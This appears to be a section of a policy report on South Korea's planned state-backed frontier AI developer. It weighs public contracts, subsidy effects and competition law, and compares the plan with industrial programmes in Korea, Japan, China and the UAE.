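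Motif and NC AI have no listed shares of their own, so funding and contracts are better measures for them. No one has published a comparison of how easily either company raised money before and after it lost. The teams' scores were so close in August that Motif and the team just above it would be a fairly good pair to compare over the following year, although a comparison of two companies can't prove much.

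The contracts suggest that the stigma has limits. The ministry chose KT's consortium for AI for Everyone ten days after eliminating Motif, and both Motif and NC AI were still members in October, according to Telecompaper's *KT consortium plans December launch for integrated AI service* (2026). SK Telecom, which had just beaten Motif in the competition, also planned to use Motif's model. Motif's inclusion in KT's bid is weaker evidence, because bids were due on 18 August, the day the ministry announced Motif's elimination, and KT had probably agreed to work with it earlier.

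### Public contracts

AI for Everyone will offer a free general-purpose chatbot and agents for particular tasks, such as public services. On 28 August, the ministry chose consortia led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao from six applicants. It wants them to launch their services by the end of 2026. At the applicants' request, it did not publish scores or rankings. It could also withhold them in the frontier project, which would make losing less damaging but the choice harder to check.

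The rules give firms outside the consortia's leadership a market. At least half of the models an operator uses must be Korean ones that meet the competition's standard of independence, according to 서 (2026), in *이통3사·카카오 '모두의 AI' 출사표⋯네이버는 불참*. At least 30 percent must be Korean models from other companies, and no more than 20 percent may be foreign. A model can qualify without having been in the competition.

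| Operator | Its main model | Other Korean models it planned to use in August |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | Upstage's Solar Open 2, Motif 3, LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 |
| KT | Mi:dm K Pro 2.5 | Upstage's Solar Pro 4, Motif 3 |
| Kakao | Kanana | LG's EXAONE and K-EXAONE 2.0 |

Motif, Upstage and LG AI Research would each supply two of the three services, so whichever team loses in February will still have public work, though the income may be small. 서 reports that the 2027 budget proposal gave the service 250 billion won, including rent for about 2,000 GPUs. At Choi's rental price, the GPUs would cost 160 billion won, leaving 90 billion for everything else. Even if the operators passed 30 percent of that on to outside model makers, the suppliers would share 27 billion won a year, about a third of the value of one team's GPUs in the competition. Such work can bring a firm users and a reputation,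 but it cannot pay for training a large model.

Naver considered joining but decided to concentrate on its own business. According to Nam, the company was reportedly concerned that the schedule and the obligation to use other firms' models would limit its return, and it already offers free AI services. Another rejection might also have hurt its reputation. The independence standard may have been another difficulty.

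Naver is still seeking some public work. In August it formed a consortium with LG CNS to bid for the ministry's project to build a cybersecurity model, according to Financial News' *K-AI alliance reshaped around 'security AI'* (2026). The 2027 proposal includes 1.86 trillion won for AI services and their use, more than seven times the budget of AI for Everyone, so other contracts should be available that do not depend on either model programme.

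The frontier project could make these rules less useful to smaller firms. If its model were clearly the best in Korea, each operator could use it to meet the requirement for other companies' models, and might drop Motif or Upstage. The ministry could prevent this by capping any one supplier's share of that 30 percent.

### A subsidised competitor

The frontier developer could undercut its rivals by more if it did not have to earn back the price of its GPUs. With the five-year write-off and electricity price assumed earlier, each GPU would cost roughly 82 million won a year, including about 5 million for electricity. That is close to what a rival would pay to rent one, so a developer that had to cover its full costs would have little advantage on chips.

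If the state did not insist on a return, the developer could ignore the purchase price of its GPUs and charge only enough to cover running costs. Electricity for each GPU would cost it about a fifteenth of what a rival pays in rent. Few Korean firms could match such prices for long. One advantage of bringing in private shareholders is that they would probably resist selling that cheaply, though they might accept losses for a year or two to win customers.

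The harm would depend on what a firm sells. Upstage and LG AI Research supply general-purpose models, so they would compete directly with the frontier model. A company that builds software for hospitals or factories could use the model in its own product and benefit from a low price. Model makers already face strong competition from free Chinese open-weight models, so the frontier developer might not change much for them in the private market. It would threaten them most in public contracts that favour Korean models over Chinese ones.

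### Whether Korea needs both programmes

Lee Seong-yeob expects users to prefer the frontier model, and said he wondered whether the government needed to continue the older programme "just to comply with the policy". Bae wrote on Facebook in September that "not all AI needed in industries has to be a massive frontier model". He says industry needs models that suit each field's cost, speed and security requirements.

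Bae is right about cost. Upstage's Solar Open uses 12 billion parameters for each token, so it needs a little over a third as much computation as Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion. For a call centre that handles millions of simple requests, this saving may matter more than the ability to solve hard mathematical problems.

But the frontier developer could sell small models too. Developers often train a small model on a large one's answers, a method known as distillation, and this usually makes the small model better than it would otherwise be. DeepSeek did this in 2025 with its R1 model. So the need for smaller models does not by itself justify keeping other developers. Bae could make a stronger case by pointing out that having several suppliers keeps prices down and would give Korea a fallback if the frontier project failed.

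The popularity of ChatGPT in Korea suggests that Lee's prediction is plausible for users who choose freely. His conclusion is weaker, because stopping the competition would save little. Supporting two teams with 1,000 GPUs each costs about 160 billion won a year at Choi's price, or 3.4 percent of the state's planned investment in the frontier project. Support for the finalists also ends in December 2027, probably before the frontier developer has trained a model on its new chips, so Korean users may have no frontier model to prefer for most of the year.

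The stronger reason to keep the competition going is that companies planned around it. The industry official who spoke to Nam said firms had committed significant resources and that the government should link any frontier project to the existing one. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, rejected the ministry's argument that circumstances had changed, saying American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the ministry designed the competition. He has a point, though in June 2025 few people would have predicted a model like Mythos within a year. If the ministry dropped its promise to the finalists, companies would have less reason to believe its terms for the much larger project.

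### Terms that would spread the benefit

The day after the Assembly passed the budget, several people asked for wider access to the new money. Kim Dong-hwan, who heads the AI company 42Maru, said the government should create early demand and judge the budget by how many companies grew through AI, not by how much the government spent. Ko Byoung-chul wants the state to be the first customer of Korean AI firms, because many have good technology but no record of sales to show other buyers. He also wants the government to build as few public chatbots as possible and buy commercial services instead, to avoid taking customers from private firms.

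Park Ji-hwan, who heads the AI reliability company ThinkforBL, accepted that a limited budget will always leave gaps, but said the government should correct those caused by uneven funding. Chae Hyo-geun, vice chairman of the Korea IT Service Industry Association, saw little in the budget for software companies. He asked for help for small firms that want to use existing AI services, since building their own would be too expensive.

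| Term | Who has asked for it | The ministry's position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | None of those who spoke to 김 | No promise for the frontier model |
| Cheap access | Chae, for small firms using AI services | AI for Everyone is free to the public; no price terms for the frontier model |
| Shared data | Choi Kyoung-jin, to avoid paying twice for datasets | Releases data from the competition; no rule for the frontier project |
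| Reserved GPUs | Ko, for small firms and universities | No quota in the new cluster; other leased GPUs partly meant for industry and universities |
| State purchasing | Kim Dong-hwan and Ko | Subsidises AI for Everyone; no general commitment to buy |

The ministry has accepted parts of these requests in other programmes but has not added any to the frontier project. It could still add them in the call for applications.

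Along with a GPU quota, Ko wants the ministry to publish its allocation rules early and keep prices affordable. The quota would be among the measures that delay the chosen developer least. By the estimates of Ho and colleagues, a developer that gave up 5 percent of its chips would fall behind by about eleven days of algorithmic progress, and one that gave up 10 percent by about three weeks. Ten percent would be 1,000 GPUs, as many as each team in the competition receives, and of a newer type. The estimates are rough, but even a delay several times longer would be a modest sacrifice for keeping another team in the field. The ministry would have to give the reserved chips to a few users at a time, because if a hundred firms shared a thousand GPUs, each could train only small models.

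Open weights would spread the benefit furthest, because any firm could run and adapt the frontier model without asking its developer. The three teams still in the competition published the weights of their first-round models, and Ryu measures the new project against China's open models, so a closed Korean model would be odd. But private investors would have less to sell if the weights were open. The government also has a reason for caution, because Bae hopes to use the model for cybersecurity and attackers could download it too. The developer could keep its newest model closed and release the weights after six months or a year if safety tests found no serious danger. Other firms would get a somewhat dated model, but it would still be useful for most industrial work.

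State purchasing could help or harm the other firms, depending on how agencies buy. If every ministry bought the frontier model because the state owned part of it, Ko's first-customer policy would become another subsidy for the chosen developer. Agencies could instead test several Korean models on their own tasks and buy the cheapest that was good enough. Small specialised models would often meet that test, which would also support Bae's argument for two tracks.

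### Competition law

Park Jeong-ha's warning in the Assembly about a monopoly concerned political favouritism, but a joint company would also raise questions under Korea's Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act. The Korea Fair Trade Commission, which enforces the act, does not appear to have announced a review, and no such company exists yet.

A large firm generally has to notify the commission when it helps set up a new company and becomes its largest shareholder. With public and private money matched equally and the private half spread over ten firms, no private investor would be the largest shareholder, so the duty might fall on the Korea Development Bank or on nobody. The commission could still examine the deal, because the ban on mergers that substantially restrict competition applies even without notification.

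The answer would depend on which market the commission looked at. In consumer chatbots, a merger of several Korean developers would hardly threaten competition while ChatGPT is so dominant. But the commission might define a much narrower market for public contracts that require Korean models. A company that combined LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage would then bring together the three teams the ministry ranked highest in August, and the state's purchasing rules would have helped create the competition problem.

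A review could also delay the project. The commission has 30 days, which it can extend by another 90, and the time it spends waiting for documents does not count. When the largest companies must notify the commission of a deal in advance, they cannot complete it until the commission approves. If the ministry chose a consortium at the end of February, even a quick review would last until late March and a full one until late June. The parties can ask for a preliminary review before they sign, which would be sensible here.

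SK and LG would face a further restriction because they are holding-company groups. Their subsidiaries generally have to own at least 50 percent of an unlisted company they control, or 30 percent if it qualifies as a joint venture. An anchor firm from either group might therefore have to invest more than it wanted or accept less control.

Rivals that cooperate on the frontier model while competing elsewhere can let their researchers share training methods, but they should not exchange prices or plans for public bids. They also should not agree to avoid hiring one another's staff, even to protect Motif from losing researchers, because that would hold down those researchers' pay and could break the law. The Act lets the commission authorise some agreements for joint research, but this would not cover price fixing between the partners' other businesses.

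The Act offers the excluded firms less protection against the subsidy itself. Korea has no equivalent of the European Union's state-aid control, under which the European Commission can forbid a government from favouring one company. The Fair Trade Commission could act if the developer sold below cost to drive out rivals, but a start-up might go out of business before the commission decided the case. A clause in the investment contract requiring the developer's prices to cover the full cost of its chips would protect such firms sooner.

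## What other state programmes show about backing one firm or several

The closest statistical test of the ministry's choice comes from Chinese manufacturing. *Industrial Policy and Competition* (Aghion, Cai and colleagues, 2015) examines whether state support raised productivity more when officials spread it across an industry or gave it to a few firms. It uses Chinese statistics bureau data on medium and large manufacturers from 1998 to 2007, with about 1.07 million yearly records after excluding firms with foreign owners or a state majority.

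They measured concentration with a Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each firm's share of the subsidies:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is 1 if one firm gets all the money, 0.5 if two firms share it equally, and 0.2 if five do. The researchers used 1 − H to measure how widely officials spread subsidies in each industry, city and year. A successful firm may attract large subsidies, which would confuse cause and effect, so they left each firm's own subsidy out of the index they used to explain its productivity.

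Spreading subsidies perfectly evenly across firms, rather than giving them all to one, raised productivity by about 3.9 percent. Productivity here means how much a firm produces from given amounts of labour, machines and materials. Tax holidays and cheap loans also worked better when more firms received them, with effects of roughly 9 to 10 percent for tax holidays and 6 to 8 percent for loans. Giving young firms more weight in the index raised the estimate for subsidies to about 10 percent. However, evenly spread subsidies slightly slowed the shift of market share towards the more productive firms, unless young firms got more of the money.

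If the main estimate applied unchanged to Korea, two developers would be about 1.9 percent more productive than one, and five about 1.2 percent more productive than two. Those gains are far too small to make up for the roughly five months a team loses by working with half the chips.

The estimate probably doesn't apply to frontier AI. A textile firm that gets a tenth of a subsidy can buy a tenth as many looms and still sell cloth, but a developer with a tenth of the chips may not finish a competitive model. Aghion and colleagues say that China's market is big enough for several producers to reach an efficient size in most industries. For smaller economies they suggest exposing subsidised firms to foreign rivals, and give South Korea as the example. They also measured whether firms made existing goods more cheaply, because their data on new products was poor.

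### The heavy industry drive of the 1970s

The South Korean policy they had in mind peaked between 1973 and 1979, when President Park Chung-hee's government promoted steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. The government's motives were close to Bae's. In 1969 President Nixon had told Asian allies that the United States would no longer defend them directly, and Korea had no arms industry of its own. The government's main tool was cheap credit, with interest rates about 5 percentage points below those on ordinary loans.

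Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, compared the targeted industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing from 1967 to 1986. He used difference-in-differences, which attributes a divergence after 1973 to the policy if the two groups had moved in parallel before then. Output in the targeted industries grew by over 100 percent more than in the others, and labour productivity by over 15 percent more. The targeted industries also became 10 percentage points more likely to export competitively. Some gains appeared only after the drive ended, so an evaluation in 1979 would have missed them.

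Kim, Lee and Shin (2021), in *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy*, used a similar method on records of individual plants from 1967 to 1987. They compared targeted industries in the three provinces with new industrial complexes to other industries elsewhere. Like Lane, they found large increases in output and labour productivity. But output per worker rises whenever workers get more machines, and once they accounted for this, the targeted industries had become no more productive than the others.

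The typical plant in those industries did improve, but production shifted towards large plants that were often not the most productive. Suppose two plants have productivity scores of 100 and 60 and each makes half the output, so the average is 80. If both improve by a fifth, to 120 and 72, but the weaker plant now makes five sixths of the output, the average is still 80.

In the targeted industries, the largest tenth of plants produced 65 percent of value added in 1968 and 93 percent in 1978, while in other industries their share stayed around 82 percent. Kim and colleagues calculate that productivity in the targeted industries would have been 40 percent higher in 1980 if this misallocation had not worsened. The plant records have no figures on machinery between 1969 and 1977, so it is uncertain when the misallocation worsened.

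The frontier project could end up backing a developer that is good at winning state support but only average at using chips. NBER's *South Korea's Industrial Policy* summarises work by Choi and Levchenko, who found that a firm with an average credit subsidy in the 1970s had 8.6 percent higher annual sales growth from 1982 to 2009 than a comparable firm without one. Their finding doesn't show whether another company would have used the credit better.

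None of these studies compares one recipient with several in the same industry. Korean steel is the closest case to backing a single developer. Lane recounts that in 1969 the World Bank and the US Export-Import Bank blocked an early Korean steel mill, and that the World Bank concluded Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". Korea built one anyway, with Japanese money and technology, through a single state-owned company now called POSCO. The first mill opened in Pohang in 1973, and POSCO became one of the world's largest steelmakers.

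POSCO is a good argument for backing one firm when a plant has to be large to be efficient, but its technical problem was easier than an AI developer's. Blast furnaces changed slowly, and POSCO could buy a proven design and learn from the Japanese engineers who had already run it. A Korean AI team can read Chinese technical reports, but the methods in them may be out of date by the time its chips arrive.

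### A telephone exchange that four rivals sold

In the 1980s Korea pooled the research of competing firms to develop TDX, a digital exchange for connecting telephone calls, and then let the firms compete for sales. The state research institute now called ETRI led the design from 1982, with a budget of about 24 billion won over five years. Engineers from Samsung, Goldstar (now LG), Daewoo and a smaller manufacturer, Dongyang, took part. All four companies then made exchanges to the common design and sold them to the state telephone operator, now KT. The first went into service in 1986.

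The same arrangement would be easier with a language model, because copying the weights costs almost nothing. One developer could train the model and license it to LG, SK Telecom, Naver and Upstage, which would compete to adapt and sell it. The developer's private shareholders would want a good price for the licences, but the developer would have several customers from the start.

TDX also had two advantages that the frontier project lacks. Its engineers knew what a digital exchange had to do, since foreign companies already sold them, and those requirements did not change much in five years. The operator was certain to buy the result, while Korean users can keep using ChatGPT.

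ETRI repeated the approach in the 1990s with CDMA, a mobile phone technology from the American company Qualcomm. Samsung and LG became major handset exporters, but they had to pay Qualcomm royalties of more than 5 percent on each phone. Pooling research built strong Korean companies but did not end their dependence on a foreign supplier. Roughly the same result can be expected from a frontier project that runs on Nvidia chips.

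### Japan's jointly owned developer

Japan chose a single developer a few months before Ryu presented the Korean plan. On 30 June 2026, its industry ministry announced 387.3 billion yen in aid for a project led by Noetra, a new company founded by SoftBank and others (Jiji Press, *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*, 2026). The total could reach 1 trillion yen, about $6.2 billion, over five years, but the later payments depend on progress (Chen, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI*, 2026). Japan could therefore spend more in total than the roughly $3.5 billion Korea plans, but it is committing less at the start.

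Noetra is much like the special purpose company that Korea is considering. NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) reports that Noetra has 44 investors, with Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda at the core. Many of the others are potential customers, such as the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, steel companies, banks and insurers. Several, including Fujitsu, Rakuten and the start-ups Sakana AI and Preferred Networks, develop their own models. The telecoms group NTT, which also builds language models, is not on the published list of major participants.

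The engineers come mainly on secondment from the core companies, Preferred Networks and AIST, a national research institute. Secondment is the arrangement most likely to suffer from divided loyalties, so Noetra will test whether rivals' researchers can work together on one model. Preferred Networks is contributing its experience with robots as well as language models (Preferred Networks, 2026).

Japan's long-term goal differs from Korea's. Noetra wants to build a reasoning model first, then by fiscal 2028 one that handles text, images, video and sound, and by fiscal 2030 one that understands physical space well enough for robots. For the first step, the ministry asked in slides from February 2026 only for a model with the same basic performance as the open models that Japanese companies commonly use. This suggests that officials did not think Japan's existing models had reached that level.

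Noetra plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, nearly three times as many as Korea. Construction starts in April 2027 and the cluster should open in June 2028. Until then Noetra will use computing power from Japanese providers. Korea could have its smaller cluster running several months earlier, which may matter more than it seems if the models both countries are trying to match keep improving.

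Noetra also has to release its trained weights within Japan while the project is still running, according to NEDO, the agency that funds it. Other Japanese firms will therefore benefit from the public money even if they own no shares in Noetra. Korea has not settled whether its developer must do the same. The condition is easier to impose in Japan because the state is giving Noetra aid and, as far as the announcements show, taking no stake. Korean investors who pay for half of a company would probably resist it.

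#### GENIAC, the scheme with many recipients

Japan also kept its older programme, GENIAC, through which NEDO has helped developers pay for computing power since February 2024. GENIAC also runs a community where developers exchange experience. Its first three rounds supported 10, 20 and 24 projects. In the first round, Preferred Networks trained a model with 100 billion parameters, and the National Institute of Informatics trained one with 172 billion. Both models fell well short of the frontier, but their developers had far less computing power than Noetra will get.

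GENIAC now concentrates on models for particular fields, and in May 2026 it invited proposals for robots. It supports each team for a limited project, after which the team can apply again. A team that gets no more money has finished its project, so nobody announces that it has lost. The Korean competition eliminates teams publicly, which gives them a stronger incentive but also creates the stigma that Ryu acknowledged.

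Preferred Networks and Sakana AI both received GENIAC support before they invested in Noetra. GENIAC, the wider scheme, seems to have given Japan people and companies that the concentrated scheme could use, although the two firms might have joined without GENIAC support. The Korean ministry hopes for the same result from its own competition.

Noetra has not stopped others from building models either. In September 2026 the National Institute of Informatics published three open models, with about 8.6 to 33 billion parameters, that companies may use commercially (春夏冬, *国産LLM「LLM-jp-4.1」公開*, 2026). Sakana AI followed in November with a 30-billion-parameter model. It was made by further training a pretrained Nvidia model, and on average it beat an Nvidia model four times its size (日本時事新聞, *サカナAI、300億パラメータの「Namazu Small」*, 2026). The Korean competition's independence rule, which eliminated Naver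 Cloud, might have disqualified Sakana too.

Korea can therefore learn from Japan how to set up a jointly owned developer, but not yet whether one works, because Noetra only began full-scale research in July.

### DeepSeek and China's chosen champions

In 2017 China's science ministry chose national champions in AI: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. It added SenseTime, for computer vision, in 2018, and more companies after that. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek only in 2023, with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Its V3 and R1 models then made it one of the best-known open-weight developers in the world.

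Chinese officials in 2017 could not have picked DeepSeek, and they had no reason to look for such a company in finance. That supports leaving room for outsiders. But Alibaba, which they picked for a different job, also makes some of the leading open models, so their choices had some value.

DeepSeek, however, does not clearly support dividing chips. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs before the United States restricted exports to China, and DeepSeek's researchers could use them without sharing with four rivals. The company was a concentrated effort with about as many chips as Korea plans to use, though its chips were much slower. China had several such efforts, funded by different people.

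Many of China's AI developers failed. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, stopped pretraining the largest models in early 2025. Chinese local governments also backed competing firms, and in March 2025 alone, funds linked to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu promised the developer Zhipu a total of 1.8 billion yuan. A country with China's market and number of engineers can let most of its developers fail and still have some of the best open-weight models, but Korea could fund far fewer attempts.

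### The UAE's Falcon models

The United Arab Emirates started with something closer to a single state developer. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre owned by the Abu Dhabi government, trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 rented GPUs and released it in September 2023. The model briefly led the main leaderboard for open pretrained models, scoring 68.7 to 67.4 for Meta's Llama 2.

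Falcon 180B did not keep that position. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek's V3, released fifteen months later, took about 3.3 × 10^24, counting only the parameters it uses for each token. Yet V3's base model scored 87 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against about 70 percent for Falcon. Abu Dhabi's extra computing power did not make up for DeepSeek's better methods and data.

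The institute's later Falcon models were much smaller, so its fall in the rankings was partly a choice. In 2024 Abu Dhabi promised $300 million to a foundation that supports open models, but it has not published what Falcon cost. The UAE no longer relies on one developer, as Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi also builds its own models. It based one of them, K2 Think, on Alibaba's Qwen.

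| Programme | State money | Recipients | Models | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Noetra | Up to 1 trillion yen over five years | One company with 44 investors, plus AIST | First due from fiscal 2026 | Too early to rank |
| Japan, GENIAC | Help with computing costs | 54 projects in the first three rounds | Many, up to 172 billion parameters | Well behind the frontier |
| China | Spread over many national and local funds | Many; DeepSeek relied on High-Flyer's money | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM | The best open-weight models |
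| UAE, Falcon | No total published; $300 million for an open-model foundation | One state institute at first | Falcon | Behind the best open-weight models |

### Which cases are a fair guide to Korea

The cases differ most clearly in minimum scale. POSCO's steel mill would have been inefficient at half the size, while most of the firms in the Chinese data could produce at almost any size. Large AI models fall somewhere in between. At the 8-bit training speed assumed earlier, half of Korea's planned cluster could repeat the final training run of either DeepSeek V3 or Falcon 180B in two or three days. Newer models need more computing, and the experiments behind them need more still, but having only 5,000 GPUs each would limit two Korean developers much less than having half a mill would limit a steelmaker.

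POSCO and TDX are less relevant to AI because both had years to copy a technology that stayed the same, and one well-run team is a sensible way to do that. Falcon and DeepSeek are better guides because AI methods can become outdated in a year. They suggest that the choice of team matters at least as much as the number of chips. But they are only two cases, and the UAE had far fewer local AI researchers than Korea has.

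Foreign customers also gave Korea's heavy industries a test that officials could not easily influence, since a shipyard that built bad ships lost its orders. The frontier developer, however, could survive on contracts from Korean ministries. Starting with the first release, the ministry could publicly compare the developer's model with the latest Chinese ones, though this would be a weaker test than exports because a developer can tune a model to a benchmark.

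The ministry would also need a way to withdraw its support. The misallocation of the 1970s fell only after Park's assassination, when a new government reversed the policy, and even then it stayed above its earlier level. China's private investors could abandon a weak developer much sooner. Japan has tied Noetra's later funding to progress, but has published little about how it will measure that. Korea could similarly give the developer 5,000 GPUs first and the other 5,000 after it meets an agreed target. The developer would lose part of the advantage of having all the chips while it waited, but if it missed the target, the ministry could give the other half of the cluster to someone else.
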